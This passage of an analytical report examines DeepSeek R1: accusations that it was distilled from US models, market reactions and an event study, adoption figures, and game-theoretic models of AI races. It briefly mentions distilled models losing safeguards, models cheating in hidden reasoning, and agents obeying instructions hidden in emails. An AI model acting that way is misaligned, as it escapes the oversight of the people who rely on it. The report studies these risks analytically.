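| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear | Yes |
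| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

Nine of the twelve models listed came out after R1, so R1 cannot have been distilled from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September 2025, outside the period the agencies gave. The list also includes "GPT-4 Nano", which is not the name of any OpenAI product and presumably means GPT-4.1 nano.

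The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" as names for both model families, including the May 2025 update to R1 and the V3.1 and V3.2 releases later that year. If so, the list could be accurate about the updates, but it would be evidence about what DeepSeek did in the months after R1's original release, and most of it would have no bearing on that release.

The listed models that predate R1 are a poor explanation for its reasoning ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were ordinary chat models without long chains of thought, and neither came near R1 in competition maths. The obvious teacher would have been o1, which is not on the list. The agencies also don't include maths among the skills they list for DeepSeek, such as legal work, creative writing and question answering, though they do include it for Moonshot AI. This omission proves little, because they present the skills as examples. GPT-4o could well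 have taught R1 skills other than reasoning, such as letter writing.

The agencies do not explain in their section on DeepSeek how they know this. Some of the advisory seems to rest on what companies had already announced. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions a claim, which Anthropic had published in February, that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Where the agencies are repeating a provider's claim, the advisory should not count as independent evidence. The agencies must also have had other sources, since Anthropic's post did not mention DeepSeek using Gemini, GPT-5 or Grok. These could be other American companies, intelligence work or both.

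The agencies claim only that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this doesn't mean the government directed them, and that "likely" hedges even the claim of awareness. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than the agencies by describing distillation as a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages. SecureWorld repeated the list of models as the source of R1's and V3's training without commenting on the dates. These reports all cover the same advisory, so they are not independent evidence.

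China has consistently rejected the accusations. Its embassy called the April memo's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered questions from The Next Web or other reporters. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the commerce ministry denied the claims to Reuters and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". DeepSeek's licence allows others to distil R1, so for that model the ministry's comparison does not address a complaint about broken terms.

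The accusations made later in 2026 mostly concern other companies. CyberScoop reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot AI in June of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. These accusations make it more believable that Chinese laboratories in general distil American models, but they are weak evidence about DeepSeek in 2024, when it had fewer users, fewer imitators and no reputation to maintain.

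### DeepSeek's denial

DeepSeek answered the accusation during peer review at *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be sure that R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them.

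The denial covers only reasoning examples, though some readers took it to be broader. The paper adds that DeepSeek did not intentionally include synthetic text from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last stage of the base model's training, and describes the rest of that training as free of synthetic data. Neither statement covers R1's non-reasoning examples, for tasks such as writing, which came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. If DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 on essays written by GPT-4o, R1 could have been trained on the same essays without making the denial false.

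Referees could not check the claim directly because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. In peer review, referees can assess whether a method would work and whether it is described clearly, but they do not audit a company's files.

### How much of R1's ability distillation could explain

R1-Zero is the best evidence on this question, because its reinforcement learning used no answers, reasoning or judgments from a teacher model. Even if all of the base model's skill at maths came from OpenAI's models, that training raised its score on the AIME maths competition by 62.3 percentage points without further help.

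Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model sometimes produces, and DeepSeek attributes the base model's ability to produce them to its training on a large amount of maths and code. Some of that text may have come from OpenAI's models, so those models may have contributed indirectly to R1's reasoning. Replications don't rule this out, because other laboratories also start from base models trained on the web. But the replications do make it unlikely that R1 could reason only because DeepSeek had secretly collected o1's chains of thought.

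Hidden distillation could have mattered more in the training steps that the finished R1 had and R1-Zero lacked. DeepSeek could have used another company's outputs in the starting examples, the later fine-tuning data or the reward models without disclosing it.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
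| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6% | 92.3% |

Almost no gains in maths, science and factual recall remained for distillation to explain, but large gains remained in programming and instruction following. The latter two skills are also closer to those that the agencies say DeepSeek took from American models. A GPT-4 model marked the ArenaHard answers, so if R1 had picked up the style of OpenAI's models, that style might have raised its score. None of this shows that DeepSeek distilled anything, because fine-tuning on DeepSeek's own examples could have produced the same gains, and DeepSeek says that it did.

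After fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning examples, and before any further reinforcement learning, R1's precursor scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for the base model. If those examples had come from OpenAI, they would have been a major shortcut. DeepSeek reports that it generated them with R1-Zero, kept only solutions with a correct answer and a readable format, and then used V3 to polish them. That account is believable because R1-Zero was already better at AIME than the model trained on these examples, and DeepSeek had access to R1-Zero's full chain of thought.

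Distillation from OpenAI therefore probably explains little of R1's reasoning ability, which made the model notable in January 2025. It could explain more of how pleasant R1 was to use, and an unknown part of the base model's knowledge. The case for deliberate distillation is stronger for DeepSeek's later models, though it depends on records that only American companies and agencies have seen. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's quoted training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. This argument matters mainly for the dispute over export controls.

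### Terms of service and the law

CyberScoop describes DeepSeek and the other companies as having "illegally" distilled American models. The advisory is more careful, and accuses them of violating the American companies' terms of use, which are a contract. If a customer breaks them, the provider can close the account and perhaps sue for damages, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime.

Copyright also applies poorly to distillation, because American law protects works with a human author and a chatbot's answer often has none. Opening accounts with false details might amount to fraud, and tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning might raise questions of trade secrecy. Either claim would depend on what specific people did with specific accounts, and nobody has published that information.

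A contract also binds only the parties that agreed to it. A hospital that downloads R1 has no agreement with OpenAI about how DeepSeek trained the model. Even if OpenAI won a case against DeepSeek, the judgment would not by itself require the hospital to delete its copy.

CyberScoop points out that authors, artists and media organisations are suing American AI laboratories for training on copyrighted work without permission. These lawsuits have no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but they make it harder for the laboratories to argue that training on someone else's text is theft, since a court that agreed might apply the same rule to them.

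### When closed capabilities leak

For risk assessment, whether distillation can transfer abilities from closed models to open ones matters more than whether DeepSeek wronged OpenAI. An assessor who measures R1's marginal risk against o1 treats o1 as independent of R1. If DeepSeek had built R1 from o1's outputs, that assumption would be false, and the release of o1 would have been one of the causes of R1.

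The comparison would still be right for DeepSeek's decision. On 20 January 2025 o1 was available whatever DeepSeek did. It would be wrong for OpenAI's. Before releasing a closed model, a laboratory would have to add the harm from any open model that its outputs helped someone to build. Let $D$ be the harm that people do with the closed model itself. Suppose that with probability $q$ its outputs allow another developer to publish an open model of similar ability $m$ months sooner, and that the open model does harm $h$ a month. The expected harm from the closed release is

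$$D + q\,m\,h.$$

In an example with invented numbers, customers commit 10 serious frauds with a closed model. There is a 40% chance of a leak that would make an open model arrive 5 months sooner, and people would commit 6 frauds a month with the open model. The expected total is $10 + 0.4 \times 5 \times 6 = 22$ frauds. A laboratory that counted only its own customers' frauds would report 10. The open model's developer should also count its contribution, because it could have kept its model private. Adding the two assessments would count the same frauds twice.

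Distillation was not the only way DeepSeek could have approached the performance of OpenAI's models. When OpenAI released o1, rivals learned that training a model to think at length before answering was worth the money. Using that knowledge broke no terms, and it may have helped DeepSeek more than any number of saved replies. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 puts that model three to six months behind the frontier, as Lawfare notes. One would expect that gap from either a successful imitator or a competent laboratory with fewer chips.

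A model distilled from another may gain its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards, but it reports no test of this. The claim is plainly true of filters, which are separate programs that training on a model's replies can't copy. A distilled model can learn refusals, because they are replies. Whether it does depends on what the developer asks the original model and which replies it keeps for training. A company collecting maths solutions will see few refusals and discard most of them.

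The RealSafe-R1 retraining and Naseh and colleagues' experiment with censored answers about Taiwan both suggest that distillation can transfer safety behaviour if the training data includes examples of it. A developer trying to catch up quickly has little reason to use its requests to the original model to collect those examples.

If the same filters block detailed questions about pathogens, a distiller will collect few answers to them. But the student model might still learn to reason well from harmless problems and then apply that skill to dangerous knowledge in its own base model. Assessors should therefore test what the open model can do with its refusals removed, rather than assume it is safe because its teacher was.

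Laboratories can make distillation harder, but some of the methods reduce safety. Hiding a model's chain of thought keeps it out of rivals' training data, but also removes a way for users to notice when the model is cheating. The American agencies recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly flagged will get worse answers and have no way to know.

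Outside safety testers are especially likely to be mistaken for distillers. Someone auditing a closed model, like a distiller, sends thousands of similar prompts in a short time, often from new accounts. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want providers to inform legitimate researchers of any change, but providers can inform only the researchers they know about. An independent auditor who didn't announce the test could unknowingly publish results for a deliberately weakened model. This can't happen with downloaded weights, because the auditor runs the same copy as everyone else.

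## Market prices and download figures

R1's release alarmed investors. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Because share prices reflected only what investors expected at the time, download counts are a better, though rough, guide to how widely people adopted R1 afterwards.

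### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement came from a particular piece of news. Pacicco, Vena and Venegoni describe the usual procedure. The analyst chooses an event window, meaning the day or days on which the news should have moved the price. The analyst then uses earlier data to predict what the share would have returned without the news. The abnormal return is the difference:

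$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - E(R_{i,t} \mid X_t)$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the actual return of share $i$ on day $t$, and $E(R_{i,t} \mid X_t)$ is the return predicted from information $X_t$ unrelated to the event. A common prediction is $\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t}$, where $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return, $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and $\alpha_i$ is the share's average return when the market is flat.

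On 27 January Nvidia fell 17.0% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. If Nvidia normally moved exactly with the market, its abnormal return was

$$-17.0\% - (-1.5\%) = -15.5\%.$$

If it normally moved twice as much as the market (an invented figure), the prediction would be −3.0% and the abnormal return −14.0%.

The S&P 500 is an awkward benchmark because it includes Nvidia and other companies affected by the same news. Milwaukee Independent reports that most American shares rose that day and that the Dow Jones index gained 0.7%. Nvidia's abnormal return relative to the Dow was −17.7%. The choice of benchmark makes little difference for a fall this large, but it could easily change the result for a company that moved by 1%.

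An abnormal return only describes prices. *Event Studies*, an online textbook chapter, explains that attributing it to the event requires further assumptions. The most important one here is that no other news moved the same shares on the same days.

### Who lost and who gained

The simplest figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. They are price changes without subtracting any predicted change, and Taboga warns against treating them as causal effects because companies were also reporting earnings at the time.

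*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers companies that might use R1 as well as those that compete with it. It compares American companies that had mentioned generative AI in investor calls during 2023 and 2024 with those that had not. *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers* (Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues, 2026) covers a few very large technology companies, and *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (2025) covers companies listed in mainland China.

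| Study | Sample | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboga | Nvidia; an index of chip companies | Close on 24 January to close on 27 January | −17.0%; −9.1% (unadjusted) |
| Zhao | 733 US companies that had discussed generative AI, compared with those that had not | 21 to 28 January | 1.2 percentage points higher |
| Zhao | US AI providers and hardware suppliers | 21 to 28 January | −4.6% |
| Alkhairi and colleagues | 11 large US technology companies | 10 days either side of the launch | Negative before, during and after |
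| *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* | 152 Chinese AI companies | Around the launch | Positive |

The result from Alkhairi and colleagues is the least convincing. If, before the launch, the shares were already doing worse than predicted, something other than R1 was probably pushing them down, or the prediction was wrong. Either could also explain the negative returns after the launch.

Zhao's result is more informative because it suggests that investors expected R1 to move profits from companies that sell AI to companies that use it. The 1.2-point advantage was worth about $200 billion in total and did not reverse over the following month. Zhao repeated the analysis for the week before the release and found no such advantage.

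Zhao attributes the gain to R1's open weights. The gain was larger for companies short of money and for those with more to lose if confidential information leaked, such as companies that spend heavily on research. A private copy of R1 would help keep that information confidential, while DeepSeek's API would not. But research-heavy companies may also have more uses for cheap AI. Any other news that week that favoured businesses interested in AI would have produced a similar pattern. Zhao compared companies within the same industry, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

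### Why the fall came a week late

*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news. By that definition, 27 January is an odd event date for the release of R1's weights, because DeepSeek had published them on 20 January. American exchanges were closed that day, but investors had four full trading days to react before the 27th. V3, the model R1 was built on, and DeepSeek's claim to have trained it at low cost had both been public for a month.

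Zhao reports that the DeepSeek app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January, the day before the exchanges opened. American Google searches for "DeepSeek" rose all week and peaked on 28 January. Taboga also says the reaction was delayed until people had seen early adoption figures and outside analyses of the model.

Investors may have needed a week to understand a technical paper, or they may have reacted to the headlines and to each other. The timing fits both explanations, but it fits less well with the idea that they were reacting to the release of the weights itself, which was the oldest part of the news about R1.

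The pattern of losses suggests that investors were worried about demand for chips. Shares in chip companies fell sharply, while shares in Meta, which buys enormous numbers of chips, rose 1.9%. A strong model that needed little computing power would be bad for companies that sell chips and could be good for those that buy them.

DeepSeek could have caused that worry without releasing the weights. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for API access, about one twenty-seventh of the prices Taboga lists for OpenAI's o1-preview. Releasing the weights made the low price more believable, because outsiders could run R1 and see how much computing it needed. With a closed model, they might have suspected that DeepSeek was selling at a loss.

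Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 with a promise to publish the weights. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5%, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. The largest losses Taboga lists were at two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Moonshot charged much more for K3 than DeepSeek had for R1, so investors had less reason to expect lower demand for chips. This supports the view that R1's low cost affected Nvidia's share price more than R1's openness did. But two events cannot settle the question, especially since a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices in July 2026.

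### Whether investors were right about chips

The day after the fall, Confino (2025) reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* that some on Wall Street thought the reaction was "overdone". Later spending on AI hardware supports their view. According to Taboga, Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which comes largely from selling AI chips to other companies, was $44 billion for February to April 2025 and $82 billion a year later, an increase of 86%.

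That growth does not prove that investors had been foolish in January 2025. A share price reflects a range of possible futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors had seen no risk to Nvidia before R1, and afterwards saw a one-in-three chance that its future profits would be half what they had expected. The share should then fall by

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 50\% \approx 17\%.$$

These investors would still have thought Nvidia was more likely than not to be fine. The later figures show only that the bad outcome had not happened by April 2026.

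The figures also don't show that R1 increased demand for chips. Taboga attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. AI use did grow. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many companies' models, weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times as much. But the models also became far more capable over those 18 months, and developers began to use them for longer tasks. To attribute the growth to cheaper models, an analyst would need to know how much traffic there would have been at the old prices.

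### Counting downloads

R1's release also led many more people to download DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 NIST reported a CAISI finding that downloads on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January, to almost eleven times the earlier level. NIST's announcement did not give the starting number, and DeepSeek was much less well known before R1, which made a large percentage increase easier.

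According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the original R1 had 24.8 million downloads on Hugging Face by 23 May 2026, the most for any model with over 250 billion parameters. The distilled version based on Alibaba's Qwen-32B had 24.7 million, and R1-0528, the May 2025 update that was harder to hijack, had 8.8 million. R1-0528 had been available for four months less than the original, but its lower total is consistent with the earlier concern that many users never install a safer version.

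Hugging Face counts any request to the address that hosts a model's files as a download, so the download figure does not show how many people used R1. Many of the requests were probably partial or repeated, since complete copies of about 670 gigabytes each would total more than 16 million terabytes.

Automated testing can greatly inflate Hugging Face's download count. If a small company's software downloads a distilled model every time it runs a test, 40 times a day, it adds 14,600 downloads a year, although only one company is using the model. A cloud host might download the full R1 once and serve it to 10,000 customers. Downloads therefore tend to overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones that people reach through a host. The count also excludes copies downloaded from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

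### The Chinese share of open models

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by measuring adoption in several ways. Lambert and Brand, who campaign for more investment in open models, also track traffic on OpenRouter and derived models, which developers make by retraining or adapting existing ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts new entries on Hugging Face, including copies and datasets. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models scientists use in their papers.

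| Measure | Date | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads of leading open models (Lambert and Brand) | To March 2026 | 56% |
| New derived models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% |
| New Hugging Face entries of Chinese or Western origin (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*) | Quarterly, after mid-2025 | 43% to 51% |
| OpenRouter traffic to the leading open models (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 72.7% |
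| Open-model use in papers that rely on one model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | To 2026 | 60.5% |

The two figures from Hugging Face entries differ partly because Lambert and Brand leave out repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads. The Chinese share is still around half or more on all five measures. In March 2025 it was only 29% of cumulative downloads.

NIST credits R1 with driving the adoption of Chinese models, but Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for about four-fifths of Chinese model downloads, with 942 million by March 2026. DeepSeek had passed 128 million in January. Lambert and Brand date the turning point for models derived from Qwen to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1. R1 could still have helped indirectly. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Baidu and Moonshot AI moved from mainly closed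 models towards open ones in the months after R1. Those companies might have made the same choice without R1.

The OpenRouter share covers only open models. In January 2026, according to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI still handled 62% of all OpenRouter traffic, close to the 64% they had when R1 came out. By July their share had dropped to 23%, although their traffic kept growing. That drop came more than a year after R1's release, so newer models are a more likely cause than R1. OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of businesses in general because they can switch models easily, and the site's figures exclude DeepSeek's own app and private copies.

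Zhao measured actual use more directly by asking 925 Chinese companies, mostly in March 2025, whether they had deployed DeepSeek. The questions were submitted through stock-exchange websites where investors can question companies. Of the 922 companies that replied, 23.2% said they had deployed it and another 31.6% said they planned to. Companies answering in front of investors had a reason to sound up to date, and some may have been using the API instead of the weights. Even so, adoption was rapid for a model about two months old.

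### How far a defect spreads

An ordinary defect does more harm when more people use the model. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter in its first four weeks. A fault affecting one query in 10,000 would have appeared about 9,750 times in those four weeks.

A single model's share is more useful than a country's for estimating this kind of spread, because a hidden weakness in R1 need not exist in Qwen just because both are Chinese. In June 2025, V3 and R1 together handled as much as 75.6% of the OpenRouter traffic to leading open models. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%. The chance that two randomly chosen tokens of this traffic both came from DeepSeek's models therefore fell from about 57% ($0.756^2$) to about 10% ($0.311^2$). A single faulty DeepSeek model could now affect much less of the traffic, even though Chinese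 models together still had over 70%.

Models with different names can share an origin. R1's most popular distilled version has DeepSeek's name on it, but DeepSeek made it by retraining a Qwen model, so it may have weaknesses from both companies' models. Models that other developers built from it may also have some of these weaknesses.

Adoption also affects whose products other companies rely on. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 models from Qwen. If developers build their tools and tests around one model family, much of what they produce will start from its maker's choices about languages, safety training and political answers.

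This reliance can end quickly when people use hosted models. Meta's Llama had 37.4% of the OpenRouter traffic to leading open models in January 2025 but had dropped out of the monthly top ten by August. Taboga mentions that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and it could presumably move again. Developers who retrain models seem slower to switch, since Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derived models in early 2026.

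Alibaba cannot withdraw the Qwen models these developers already have, but it can stop publishing new ones. The developers would then have to keep using an ageing model or repeat their retraining and safety tests on another model family.

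## Race models and the record of how governments and laboratories responded

Much of the alarm about R1 was fear that a close rival would push American laboratories and governments into a race in which they skimped on safety. Game theorists had modelled such races years before R1, and under some of their assumptions a strong public release makes a race safer.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

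*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

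A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which would give it a payoff of about $s - \Delta$. Letting the leader win gives it $(1 - e)s$. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

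$$(1 - e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still keeps the laggard from overtaking it. That level is $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the lead, or 1 if the lead is greater than $e$. A narrow lead therefore forces the leader to choose less safety.

A team that knows only its own capability cannot adjust its safety level to how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals. With $n$ teams, each chooses a safety level of $c/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $c$ is its capability and $e$ is the enmity between teams. More capable teams can choose more safety because they will probably win anyway.

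Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of $1.5/2 = 0.75$, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If they know each other's, the leader sees that it is only 0.2 ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. When the gap is wide, this knowledge reduces the risk. A leader at 1.9 facing a rival at 0.7 would choose a safety level of 0.95 if it didn't know the rival's capability, and complete safety if it did.

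Averaged over all possible capabilities, the close races outweigh the others. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

On this model, R1 could have raised the danger by revealing that a Chinese company was close behind OpenAI, or by adding competitors, which makes a bigger difference in the table. Open weights might add competitors because a new team could start from R1, but that team would still need chips and researchers to compete at the frontier. However, when teams know only their own capabilities and $\mu$ is large, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took a gamble.

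### When the same knowledge makes a race safer

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating state $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}},$$

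where the $e$ in the formula is now the usual mathematical constant. The number $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1, 77% if $m$ is 6, and almost always if $m$ is 30. As $m$ grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ is high. In the example they plot, the switch comes at $m = 6$. When $m$ is low, luck plays a large part and cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals stop cutting it. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly as $m$ falls, and can end up taking more risk than states that know each other's.

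The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both find public knowledge more dangerous when small leads decide the race and enmity is high. In some other cases, public knowledge is safer in the 2013 model. With two teams, $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, its formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when teams know each other's capabilities and 56% when they know only their own.

R1's effect on the danger therefore depends partly on how much a small lead in AI is worth. For ordinary products it seems worth fairly little. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek matched it in maths four months later, and OpenAI stayed in business. People who expect AI to automate AI research think a small lead could soon become a permanent one, in which case $m$ would be high.

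R1 may also have changed $m$. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high values of $m$ with technologies where the path to success is clear, and DeepSeek's technical paper made the path to a reasoning model much clearer. DeepSeek could have published that paper without releasing the weights.

In other models, a close race is not always the more dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap is more dangerous if enmity is high.

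These models treat safety work only as something that slows a laboratory down. Some of it also improves the product, since customers don't want an agent that invents results or obeys instructions hidden in an email. The basic models also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which makes them too optimistic, because real laboratories release products even when they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this second assumption. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is at its maximum and neither knows its own or the other's capabilities, each chooses half the safety level it would in the basic model (unless that level would have been at the maximum). Caution still slows each laboratory, but it now protects against only half the risk.

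### Sputnik and the missile gap

The investor Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment". Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Soviet satellite as their example of a close race made riskier by public information. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated its progress. After the launch in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American project a higher priority. An American test failed that December, and an American satellite reached orbit the following month.

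Their account of the missile race describes a different danger, that a country may race against a rival that is not ahead. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built up its own force in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

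Open weights make a mistake of that kind less likely because outsiders can check a model's abilities and running costs, though they could not confirm from R1's weights what DeepSeek had spent on training. But an impressive closed demonstration can set off a reaction by itself, as when the Soviet Union alarmed Washington without publishing its rocket designs.

### Race talk in Washington

On 27 January 2025, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. According to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), he also considered it good news that China might have found a faster and cheaper way to build AI. Quartz reports that he told Republican lawmakers American companies would spend less and hopefully reach the same solution. These remarks frame AI as a race, but a buyer might also react this way to a lower price.

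Trump's AI policies came before the alarm over R1. Meyer (2025) notes that the $500 billion infrastructure plan Trump promoted was already public. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. On 23 January, he signed an executive order that made American "global dominance" in AI official policy. David Sacks, his AI adviser, then wrote on X that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, although R1 could not have caused that decision.

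In a submission to the White House on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) said R1 mattered less for its abilities than "as a gauge of the state of this competition", and that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It wanted the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. In exchange, companies would cooperate with the government voluntarily. OpenAI argued that state rules would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones.

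In its submission, OpenAI cites Chinese competition to ask for fewer safety obligations. R1 strengthened its argument, but OpenAI had wanted much of this already. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and it says most of the submission's proposals come from its Economic Blueprint, which it first published a week before R1.

The submission's discussion of openness is also careless. It warns that users of DeepSeek's free models give up their privacy because Chinese law can require the company to hand over data. That applies to DeepSeek's app and API, not to copies of the models that users run themselves.

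### Whether laboratories cut safety work

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to announcing a change of pace. On 27 January he praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* includes his less-quoted continuation, that the company was mostly excited to carry on with its research roadmap.

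The first major release after that promise was o3-mini, on 31 January. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would ship in about two weeks, so it arrived on schedule. OpenAI may have brought other releases forward, but showing this would require its internal release calendar from before R1.

In February, after R1's release, OpenAI began showing users more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning. Competition is a likely reason, since DeepSeek had made R1's full chain of thought visible. The change may even have helped safety a little, though a summary gives users less to check than the original text.

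OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company updated on 15 April 2025, sets out what OpenAI will do before it releases a model that could contribute to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability in biology, for instance, if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model without strong safeguards.

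A section headed "Marginal risk" adds an exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- Lowering the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
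- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

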